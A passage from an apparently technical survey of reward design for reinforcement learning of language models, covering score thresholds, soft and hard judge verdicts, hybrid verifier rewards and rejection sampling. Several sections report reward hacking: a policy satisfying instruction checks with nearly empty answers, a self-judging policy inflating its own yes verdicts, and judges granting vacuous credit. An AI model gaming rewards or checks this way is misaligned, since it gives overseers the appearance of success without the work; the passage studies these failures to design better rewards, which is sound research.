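Models trained with lower thresholds scored higher, but each model was apparently tested at the threshold it was trained with, because the reward is also the evaluation metric. Any model would score lower on a stricter test, so all four would have to be evaluated at the same threshold to show which training threshold works best. The results do suggest that 0.95 is too strict for this agent. At that threshold, it passed only about 13 of 300 test cases, and T³ didn't help, though it had at the other thresholds.

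Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, measured both the errors and the final performance. They trained a model to translate English mathematics problems into five languages and to solve them there. To score a translation, the model attempts the translated problem six times, reasoning in English, and the translation earns 1 if at least one attempt is right. If all six fail, the translation may be bad, or the problem may simply be too hard. Liu and colleagues therefore trained translation only on problems whose English originals the model solved at a rate of at least θ. This cut-off selects prompts instead of judging answers, but it changes the error rates of the verdict:

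| θ | False negatives | False positives | J | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31.3% | 5.3% | 0.63 | 44.1% |
| 1/6 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.88 | 46.6% |
| 1/3 | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.93 | 47.4% |
| 1/2 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 0.94 | 45.3% |

J is calculated on the assumption that each error rate is a share of the right or wrong translations. The final score is the share of test answers that were correct and in the language of the question. J keeps rising with θ, but the final score falls at θ = 1/2 because too few problems remain for translation training. Choosing the cut-off by verifier errors alone would therefore make it too strict.

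The benefit of filtering is smaller than it looks in the table. The unfiltered score of 44.1% matches that of a version that also lacked the hints the method gives the model when all its attempts in the target language fail. With hints but no filter, the score was 46.5%, so the filter appears to add only 0.9 points, less than the 2.1-point range across the three cut-offs.

Liu and colleagues also tried a graded translation reward. It gave 1 if the solve rate on the translation was less than 0.2 below the rate on the original, 0.5 if it was lower than that but above zero, and 0 if no attempt succeeded. The final score was 46.8%, against 47.4% with the pass/fail reward. They suggest that six attempts are too few to measure a solve rate precisely. If a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time, all six attempts fail only 1.6% of the time. But the translation's measured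 solve rate falls at least 0.2 below the original's by chance about one time in five, so the extra reward level adds many errors.

Graded rewards did better in *REVEALER* (2025), which trained a model to judge whether each element of a text description appears in an image. Accuracy was 79.6% when the reward depended on how close the judgment was to the correct label, and 77.5% when the reward depended only on whether the judgment was right. The graded reward was computed directly from the label, so it had none of the sampling noise in R3S. Neither difference is large, but together they suggest checking how precisely the scorer measures the extra levels before using them.

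### A separate threshold for each prompt

Because a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, a score of 0.5 can mean different things on two prompts. In the earlier example, τ = 0.5 gives a J of 0.38. If another prompt's scores are all one unit higher or lower, the same threshold gives a J of only 0.24. A fixed threshold can therefore be too lenient on one prompt and too strict on another, even if the reward model ranks the answers to both equally well.

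Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech adopted per-prompt thresholds after a model trained with a pass/fail reward learned to satisfy the checks with nearly empty answers (*From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, 2026). They were training the model to follow checkable instructions in Russian. When asked to answer a statistics question as an acrostic on the word "EXAMPLE", it wrote only the seven letters.

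Their fix extends the recipe from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which combines the verifier's reward with a reward model's score and a fixed threshold. Let V be the verifier's reward, S the reward-model score and α the threshold:

- an answer that passes the check earns V + 1 if S is above α;
- an answer that passes the check earns V − 0.5 if S is at or below α;
- an answer that fails the check earns V.

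Tsymboi and colleagues set the threshold α for each prompt to the average reward-model score of eight answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-235B. With this threshold, their 8-billion-parameter model followed 80.2% of instructions on a Russian instruction-following benchmark. It followed 79.3% with a threshold based on answers from its own starting version, 79.1% with one based on a reference answer, and 79.4% with a length penalty alone. These differences are small and reported without margins of error. These results also don't include the original fixed threshold, which would be the most useful comparison.

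The rule can still reinforce empty answers. If passing the check is worth 1 and failing it is worth 0, an empty answer that passes earns 0.5. When every other answer in the group fails, the empty one scores above the average, so GRPO makes it more likely. The penalty works only when the group also contains better answers that pass. For a policy that rarely satisfies the constraints, a designer could avoid this problem by scoring empty answers no higher than a fail.

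*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) presents CALIF, a method that measures how likely the response would be if the prompt contained the request without the added constraints. CALIF compares this likelihood with a lower and an upper bound set for each prompt. Below the lower bound, the response earns only the verifier's reward. Between the bounds, a response that the verifier rewards also earns a fixed bonus, and above the upper bound it earns nothing. The policy therefore can't gain by raising the likelihood without limit, as it could with a single threshold.

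### Thresholds that move with the policy

As a policy improves, a fixed threshold may pass nearly all its answers, leaving few groups with both passes and fails. A designer can avoid this by setting τ at a percentile of the current policy's scores, for example so that the top quarter of answers passes. This keeps the pass rate steady, but a pass then depends on how an answer ranks among the policy's current answers, so a score that passes early in training may fail later.

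In the two-distribution example, the top-quarter threshold rises from 0.80 when the policy is right 10% of the time to 1.61 when it is right 90% of the time. At 1.61, it fails 73% of the right answers, and J has fallen from 0.37 to 0.22. The best threshold for GRPO with large groups falls instead, from about 1.1 at a 10% success rate to 0.5 at 50% and −0.1 at 90%. Once most answers are right, training depends on the rare fails, so a fail needs to be a reliable sign of a wrong answer. A percentile threshold, which rises as the policy improves, therefore suits tasks such as writing, where a good answer can still get better, more than tasks with a definite right answer.

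When GRPO uses raw scores, the group average already acts as a moving boundary, like a percentile threshold, and rises as the policy improves. Raw scores also preserve how far apart the answers score, which a percentile threshold discards.

There is little evidence on moving thresholds. Zou and colleagues moved the threshold for ending a training episode, but not the reward threshold. They ended an episode once the agent's estimate of the user's preferences had almost stopped changing, and every six training steps they reset the cut-off to a percentile of the changes made by the current policy. The 60th percentile gave a score of 60.3%, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training and 50.7% for the best fixed cut-off. But the 40th and 80th percentiles both gave about 44%. Because the large gain appeared at only one setting, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

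A schedule that raises τ at fixed times is simpler. The designer could start with a threshold that some answers pass and raise it later. This carries the same risk on tasks with a definite right answer, because a higher threshold eventually fails more right answers than necessary.

### Soft and hard verdicts from a judge

When a judge answers yes or no, a hard reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no, while a soft reward is the probability the judge assigned to yes. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, using a judge that checks answers against a reference answer.

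Their hard verdict is a random draw from the judge's probabilities. An answer with a 70% probability of yes therefore earns 0.7 on average under either reward, and J is the same for both. What the soft reward removes is the luck of the draw. If one answer has a 70% probability of yes and another 60%, hard verdicts put the first ahead 28% of the time, put the second ahead 18% of the time and tie otherwise. The soft reward always puts the first ahead. (A judge that always gave its more probable reply would pass both, which amounts to a threshold of 50%.)

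Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 university exam questions from many subjects. The judge was either a large general model or a small specially trained one. The table shows accuracy on 6,000 test questions.

| Algorithm | Judge | Hard verdicts | Soft verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
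| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |

Soft verdicts raised the score by 1.9 to 3.9 points with the first two algorithms but did not raise it with REINFORCE++, a later variant of REINFORCE. With hard verdicts from the 72B judge, changing the algorithm alone moved the score by up to 3.7 points, so soft verdicts are at best one of several ways to get a gain of that size. On mathematics questions, the scores from the two rewards were always within a point of each other. Su and colleagues think the judge was nearly certain about those answers, in which case its probabilities would be close to 0 or 1.

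A soft score that doesn't come from a judge can be much worse than a hard one. When Su and colleagues replaced a simple check for the reference answer with the share of words that the response and the reference had in common, accuracy on mathematics fell by 10 to 16 points. With REINFORCE, the model scored lower than it had before training. The overlap score partly measured wording, because extra words lower it even when the answer is correct.

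If a judge's probabilities aren't available, a designer can ask the judge several times. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) turns each request into a checklist of yes/no criteria, samples several verdicts per item and combines them into a soft reward. This takes more computation and still leaves some noise, since averaging eight verdicts would estimate a true probability of 70% to within about 16 percentage points. The checklist also introduces partial credit, so an answer that meets two of three requirements earns two-thirds of the reward even if the user needed all three.

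The developers of the model Step 3.5 Flash instead mapped their judge's output to two reward values. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the middle category on the judge's scale often disagreed with expert preferences, and that using two values gave clearer learning signals and faster convergence, though it gives no figures for this change. A middle category is worth keeping if experts also place its answers between the good and the bad ones, which a designer can check on a small labelled sample before training.

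## Combining a pass/fail check with finer scores

A simple way to combine a verifier's reliability with a reward model's detail is to add their scores, but the sum can rank a wrong answer above a right one. Suppose the verifier gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, while the reward model gives them 1 and 6. Averaging the two scores gives the right answer a reward of 1 and the wrong answer a reward of 3. A combined reward therefore needs a rule that stops the reward model's score from outweighing the pass/fail result.

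### Ranking answers within each verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) introduced such a rule, called HERO, in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. HERO splits each prompt's group of answers into passes and fails and rescales the reward-model scores within each set. Among the fails, the lowest score becomes −α, the highest becomes +α, and the others keep their relative positions in between. HERO rescales the passes the same way, to a range from 1 − β to 1 + β. The table shows a group of six answers with α = β = 0.1.

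| Answer | Verdict | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 5 | 1.1 | +1.18 |
| B | Pass | 3 | 1.0 | +0.99 |
| C | Pass | 1 | 0.9 | +0.79 |
| D | Fail | 6 | 0.1 | −0.79 |
| E | Fail | 2 | 0.0 | −0.99 |
| F | Fail | −2 | −0.1 | −1.18 |

D has the highest reward-model score but gets a lower reward than C, the worst of the passes. A fail gets at most α and a pass at least 1 − β, so as long as α + β is below 1, no fail can outrank a pass, whatever their scores.

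This protection can also penalize correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects. If D is a correct answer in an unusual format, HERO raises its advantage only from −1 to −0.79, so the update still makes D less likely. D can get a positive advantage only in a group where no answer passes.

HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward-model scores vary more, with weights from 0.4 to 3 in the experiments. A prompt with an average standard deviation got 1.7, one with a value 0.5 higher got 2.9, and one with a value 0.5 lower got 0.5. The published formula multiplies the reward by this weight, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel, as in the *Video-ToC* example. The weight can have an effect only if the team applied it to the advantages or left out the division. With the weighting, the average on easily checked problems rose from 60.8% to 62.0%. On HardVerify-Math,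 a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, the score rose from 69.4% to 73.2%, a difference of about ten problems.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems, with AceMath-7B as the reward model. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2% on the easily checked test problems and 47.1% on the others.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
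|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every row and also had the highest averages with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Its lead with Qwen was smallest after training on the hard-to-check problems, even though a second score should help most there. The selection method may explain this. The team generated solutions to a pool of problems and put the problems whose solutions failed the checker into the hard-to-check set, so that set must include problems the model simply got wrong.

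The rescaling matters more than adding a second score. An equal mix of verdict and reward-model score gave 58.7% on the easily checked tests and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the verifier alone. Training on the reward model alone eventually collapsed on the hard-to-check problems. The average reward-model score climbed past 30 while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to nearly zero. The table's figures for that reward therefore presumably come from before the collapse.

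HERO requires running a 7-billion-parameter reward model once on every answer from a 4-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model doesn't seem necessary, since with a 72-billion-parameter one the policy scored 0.8 points higher on the easily checked tests but 1.8 points lower on HardVerify-Math.

### When every answer in the group fails

Most of HERO's gain on the easily checked tests seems to come from ranking failures. When Tao and colleagues graded only the failing answers and gave every pass the same reward, the average was 61.4%, close to the full method's 62.0%. Grading failures lets the policy learn from groups in which no answer passes, but in those groups the narrow range from −α to +α gives less protection than it appears to.

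If three failing answers have reward-model scores of 6, 2 and −2, HERO gives them rewards of 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The nonzero advantages are as large as those in a group with real passes. Scores of 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00 would give the same result, so the reward model alone determines a full-sized update even when its scores barely differ. Tao and colleagues checked its rankings in groups that contained both passing and failing answers. It usually placed passes above fails, but in 13.7% of the groups it did little better than chance. Its rankings of answers that are all wrong are harder to check and probably less accurate. To keep the finer score's influence small, a designer should shrink the advantages after normalization instead of narrowing the reward range.

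*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a finer score only in these all-fail groups and scores every other group with the verifier alone. The finer score comes from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. A step's credit is the sum of its own rating and those of all later steps. If three steps are rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method then normalizes the credits within the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

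All-fail groups are common. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received no reward on 45.6% of the prompts from the MATH dataset and 82.9% of those from a harder set. After one pass through the data, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. The process reward model has to run only on these groups, so their share also determines how much computation it adds.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% across six mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 27.8% with VeriGate. Removing the gate, so that step ratings replaced the verdict on every prompt, lowered the average to 21.7%. Training only on a single score per answer, computed from the step ratings, gave 10.0%. These results are good evidence for giving the verifier's verdict priority over the step ratings. The evidence that the step ratings help is weaker, because more than two-thirds of the gain over GRPO came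 from one benchmark, AMC.

Summing the later ratings also introduces an error, because if the ratings are positive, early steps get more credit than late ones regardless of quality. An answer with three steps each rated 0.5 gets credits of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so in a group of such answers the update would reinforce every first step and discourage every last one.

### Building a score from yes/no questions

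A designer can also ask a judge several yes/no questions about an answer and use the share of yeses as the reward, instead of adding a score to a single verdict. This makes the reward graded even though each question is pass/fail. Five equally weighted questions give six possible rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and unequal weights can give up to 32. As with other partial credit, an answer can earn most of the reward and still be useless.

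Yes-or-no judgments on separate principles are less vague than a single score. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that people find it hard to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4 out of 5, and easier to agree on whether an answer is concise. The team, at NVIDIA, started from about 41,000 prompts with written human feedback on the answers. They used a language model to extract principles from the feedback, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", and to judge whether the answer met each one (yes, no or partially), quoting the feedback as evidence. They dropped the "partially" cases (13.8%) and kept a principle only if the other annotators had raised a similar one. This left about 100,000 of 1.2 million principles. Three people checked 126 of these, and the majority agreed with 88.9%.

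They then trained reward models to predict yes or no for whether an answer satisfies a given principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no), so here too binary labels lead to a graded reward. It equals 0 at a 50% probability of yes, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% raises the reward slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, which is useful if the reward model's confidence is accurate but harmful if it is overconfident. Each training prompt has only one principle, so a wrong answer can still get a high reward for being clear.

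On Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Qwen3-32B scored 44.0% before training, 47.5% after training with an ordinary reward model built from comparisons, and 55.6% after training with RLBFF. But the two reward models differed in more than their labels. RLBFF's reasoned step by step before each verdict, which takes over 10 seconds per answer, while the ordinary one takes less than 0.1 seconds. A fast version without reasoning gives a fairer comparison of how well the reward models judge answers. It scored 76.3% on JudgeBench, and the ordinary reward model scored 68.9%. The fast version scored only 70.9% when it had to use the same principle for every question, so much of its lead came from choosing a principle for each category. The principle chosen for reasoning questions was "ethical compliance", which is hard to justify except by its score. Wang and colleagues did not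 compare yes/no labels with a five-point scale in training.

### Separate checks with or without partial credit

Breaking a request into items changes both how the judge evaluates an answer and what the model is rewarded for, and most experiments make both changes at once. *Soft-SVeRL* compared its checklist reward with a single verdict on the whole answer. Before training, the model scored 73.9% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

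| Judge | Single verdict | Share of items met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The checklist helped the weaker judge and made little difference with the stronger one. The paper attributes the benefit partly to averaging, which makes the reward less noisy. But averaging also shrinks the gap between the rewards for a complete answer and a near miss. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, the size of that gap matters only relative to the noise.

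The judges' measured accuracy makes it possible to estimate this. On single items, the 20B judge passed 87.3% of those that the answer met and 28.3% of those it did not, a J of 0.59. Its verdicts on whole answers had a J of only 0.14. Suppose a request has five items, the judge's errors are independent, and one answer meets all five while another misses one:

| Reward | Average, all five met | Average, one missed | Gap divided by noise |
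|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Share of items met | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 only if all five items pass | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

Noise here means the standard deviation of the reward. Both checklist rewards separate the two answers much better than the single verdict does, and paying partial credit makes almost no difference. The improvement comes from asking easier questions. (The single verdict's J may understate its value, because the judge sometimes rejected answers for reasons that the rule-based labels ignore.)

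*AdvancedIF* (2025) tested this directly by keeping the checklist fixed and changing only the reward. A reward of 1 for meeting every item and 0 otherwise gave a score of 58.1, the share of items met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two gave 55.7. The all-or-nothing reward may have led partly because the benchmark counts success the same way. Under the mix, an answer that meets four of five items gets 0.4 and a complete one gets 1. This strongly favors complete answers when a group contains one, but in a group without one, GRPO's rescaling cancels the halving of partial credit.

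The graded form also did better in two other comparisons. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a sum of yes/no items gave better results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, than either a pass/fail reward for the final answer or a judge's mark on a scale. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with a verifier that splits a prompt into sub-questions, such as whether the picture contains two dogs, and gives a reward equal to the share that the image satisfies.

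Liu and colleagues support their design with a measure of ranking accuracy, which is how often the reward correctly orders two images that satisfy different numbers of sub-questions. Partial credit scores 100% by definition if the verifier makes no mistakes. But the measure treats correct order among failures as a gain in itself, and for programs that order has often predicted full solutions poorly.

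Images may be different, because adding a missing object to an image rarely requires starting again. On GenEval, a benchmark of whether images match their prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5's score rose from 0.66 to 0.77 with the graded verifier and to 0.68 with a pass/fail one. FLUX.1's score rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with the graded verifier and to 0.70 with the pass/fail one. These differences are large, but the team trained the two verifiers differently, and the graded one was also somewhat better at judging images. The team could have isolated the effect of partial credit by using the graded verifier for the pass/fail condition too, giving a reward of 1 only when it answered yes to every sub-question.

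The list of items is a new source of error. In *Soft-SVeRL*, with the 20B judge and 200 training steps, the IFEval score reached 75.1% with checklists written by the policy's starting version, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9% with the true requirements. A judge may also tick an item that a response merely claims to satisfy, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls vacuous credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026) limits the damage from serious faults with a veto. If the judge confirms a failure that the list names in advance, the response loses its credit for both the final answer and the other items.

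Checklists also take a lot of compute. Most of those in *Soft-SVeRL* had five to eight items, so a group of eight answers needed 40 to 64 calls to a judge that reasons before replying. Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a second model but allows a worse error, since the policy can raise its reward by giving more yes verdicts. The IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. With labelled examples, repeated votes and a penalty on yes verdicts for failing answers, it reached 77.0%, still well below the result with a separate judge.

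### Changing from one reward to the other during training

A schedule uses the finer reward in one phase of training and the pass/fail verdict in another. Starting with the finer reward should help a policy that rarely passes, and ending with the verdict should correct any bad habits it learned. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested both orders with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The hard reward gave credit for an exact match and a little for the right format. The continuous reward combined how close the answer was to the right number, the model's confidence in its text, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

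Training lasted 200 steps. In the continuous-to-hard schedule, the weight on the hard reward was 0 until step 50, rose evenly to 1 at step 150 and stayed there. At step 75, for example, the reward was 25% hard and 75% continuous. The other schedule ran in reverse.

| Reward | Accuracy on 100 test problems |
|---|---|
| Hard | 40% |
| Continuous | 28% |
| Continuous to hard | 33% |
| Hard to continuous | 33% |

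With 100 problems and one run per reward, a 7-point difference could easily be luck. Still, nothing in these results favours a schedule. According to the abstract, the hybrids made training more stable, but the continuous-to-hard run had the least stable rewards of the four. The continuous reward was also a poor guide, because when the right answer is 42, an answer of 43 gets 0.98 on the main closeness term even though it may come from a completely different method. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing scoring brought no gain in the programming experiments by Li and colleagues either, and their partial credit measured the task more directly.

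A schedule requires no computation beyond the two rewards, but the designer has to choose when to switch, and even a gradual switch can have an abrupt effect. At step 149, the continuous reward has a weight of 1%. If all four answers to a problem are wrong and have the same format, their rewards differ only through that 1%, and GRPO scales the differences up to full-sized advantages. On the hardest problems, the continuous reward therefore keeps its full influence until step 150 and then loses it all at once. To phase it out smoothly, a designer would have to normalize the two rewards separately and apply the changing weights to their advantages.

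## Keeping passing answers and discarding the rest

Rejection sampling uses the score only to choose which answers the model will imitate. One round has four steps, and developers can repeat it:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as a common number.
2. Score every answer with a verifier, a reward model or a judge.
3. Keep the answers that meet a selection rule and discard the rest.
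4. Fine-tune the model on the kept answers, which raises the probability of every token in them.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model, if another round seems worthwhile.

### Three selection rules

The table applies three rules to scores from one of Lambert's examples, in which a reward model scores four answers to each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Scores | Threshold of 0.75 | Best answer per prompt | Best five overall |
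|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | none | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | none | 0.6 | none |

The threshold leaves prompts 1 and 5 without data. Taking the best five answers overall leaves out prompt 5 and uses prompt 3 twice. Taking the best answer per prompt covers every prompt, but it would keep an answer to prompt 5 even if all of them were bad. With a pass/fail verifier, if every answer to a prompt fails, they all tie for best and this rule keeps a failing one, so a designer should also require a pass.

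Losing some prompts may not hurt training much. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on correct answers written by another model, Qwen3-4B. Sampling 128 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems worked about as well as sampling 4 answers to each of 16,000. But they chose the 500 problems at random, whereas a threshold tends to remove the hardest ones.

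### STaR, RAFT, ReST and their successors

*STaR* (2022) had a model write step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned the model on them. When the model got a problem wrong, *STaR* gave it the correct answer, had it write a solution leading to that answer and added the solution to the training set. The method works less well when a model can often guess the correct answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses will be correct, so two-thirds of the kept solutions will contain unsound reasoning.

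RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) samples several answers per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and continues training the current model on them, whereas STaR goes back to the original model in every round. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) uses one batch of samples for several rounds of fine-tuning, raising the score threshold each time. On the twenty scores above, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would keep twelve, five and one answers, so the training set would improve but soon become very small.

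GRPO and similar methods have since become the usual choice for training reasoning models, and rejection sampling often supplies the examples for a separate fine-tuning stage, as it did at DeepSeek. Some newer methods combine the two. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the scores to select the beginnings of answers. The policy then writes new endings and learns from them through a version of GRPO, instead of imitating the old endings.

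### What the model learns to imitate

Suppose developers sample from the starting model π₀ and keep every answer that passes. The kept answers are then samples from what we can call the filtered model, which is the starting model conditioned on passing:

p(y) = π₀(y) · v(y) / Z

Here v(y) is 1 if answer y passes and 0 if it fails, and Z is the starting model's success rate. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) points out that of all models that always pass, this one is the closest to the starting model.

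Fine-tuning moves the policy π towards the filtered model. The forward KL divergence, a measure of how badly π covers the answers that p gives, is

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y)

The first sum doesn't contain π, so training can't change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the average of −log π(y) over the kept answers, which is the loss that fine-tuning minimizes. Fine-tuning on them therefore minimizes the forward KL divergence to the filtered model.

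Suppose the starting model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, by method B 9% and by method C 1%, and fails otherwise. The filtered model uses the methods 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the time, so their relative proportions are unchanged. A policy that never used method C would have an infinite forward KL divergence, so the loss penalizes dropping even rare methods. An average pass/fail reward does not, since a policy that always used method A would get the maximum reward. The filtered model also keeps lucky guesses that the verifier passes, in the same proportion to other passing answers as before.

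The training objective also depends on how many answers developers keep per prompt. Keeping the same number for every prompt corresponds to the log p objective described earlier. If developers keep every passing answer, a prompt with a 90% success rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% rate, and the first update points, on average, in the same direction as REINFORCE's.

Other selection rules produce other target distributions. If a rule keeps answer y with probability a(y), the kept answers follow a distribution proportional to π₀(y) · a(y). When developers keep the best of four answers, one that beats half of the model's answers is kept 12.5% of the time, and one that beats 90% of them is kept 73% of the time. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that each such target also maximizes some reshaped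 reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their experiments used models that generate things like images and molecules, but the proof is general.

### Repeated rounds

A second round samples from the fine-tuned model. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, this round would change nothing, because conditioning on a pass twice is the same as doing it once. But real rounds use few samples. There is an 85% chance that a batch of 16 answers contains no example of method C, and a model that trains without one will probably use the method even less in the next round. Nothing in the later rounds moves the policy back towards the original proportions. Restarting from the original parameters, as STaR does, only partly helps, because the training examples still come from the latest model.

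In *EvolveSearch*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) alternated such rounds with reinforcement learning to train a web-search agent. They kept attempts with a reward of at least 0.7. The reward could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so any threshold above 0.5 would have kept the same attempts, those with the right format and a correct answer. Of these, they chose the attempts with the most searches, so the final set was not a fair sample of the passing attempts. After three rounds, the agent averaged 76.2% on question sets like those it had trained on, compared with 73.8% for reinforcement learning alone. On other question sets, the difference was only half a point.

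### Training with and without the failures

Rejection sampling does surprisingly well compared with methods that also learn from failures. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems. They used 1,024 prompts per round and four answers per prompt, and tuned the settings separately for each method. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

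| Method | Learns from failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ adds two corrections to RAFT because the model changes while it trains on a batch of samples. It weights each token by how much the token's probability has changed since sampling, and it clips that weight. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

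RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. By then the RAFT++ policy had become much less varied. Loosening the upper clipping limit preserves more variety, and when Xiong and colleagues did this with the Llama model, RAFT++ improved in the later rounds.

Learning from failures can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues gave REINFORCE a reward of −1 for each failure, so when all four answers to a prompt failed, the update pushed down the probability of all four without indicating a better answer. Removing those prompts helped more than any other single change they tried. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it skips such prompts. That explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting the four answers' mean reward from each answer's reward in REINFORCE also cancels these updates, but it brought no improvement in their tests.

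In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset, using only the model's right answers in one run and only its wrong answers in another.

| Answers used in training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
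| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The run that trained on correct answers resembles rejection sampling with a new batch at every step, and it lost 5.7 points of pass@256. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including those that lead to other correct solutions. Lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the alternatives in proportion to the probability they already have. Lowering wrong tokens therefore works well only if the model already favours good alternatives, as a model with extensive mathematics training does.

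Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models and got less favorable results. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only the right answers or only the wrong ones raised the reward, but less than training on both. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on either alone made the model worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when it trained only on right answers, and eventually produced garbled text when it trained only on wrong ones. Wrong answers do seem to contain useful information, but whether training on them alone works probably depends on the model.

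When every answer to a prompt passes, GRPO makes no update, while rejection sampling adds more examples of something the model can already do.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did less well. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had seen, came close, and adding about 98,000 incorrect ones made it equal or better. But the answers came from a larger model or from the model that GRPO had already trained. Fine-tuning can therefore pass on what reinforcement learning found, but the comparison does not show whether the starting model could have done as well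 by fine-tuning on its own correct answers.

### Whether to keep near misses

The result with incorrect answers is surprising if the purpose of rejection sampling is to remove them. A small experiment, *Graded Verifier vs Binary Filter*, suggests the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B retried problems it had failed. One run kept only the correct solutions. The other kept every solution that scored above 0.3 on a rough scale for partly correct work, and gave more weight to those with higher scores.

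| Kept answers | Number | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | about 3,200 | 40.1% | 53.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | about 5,500 | 40.1% | 44.3% |

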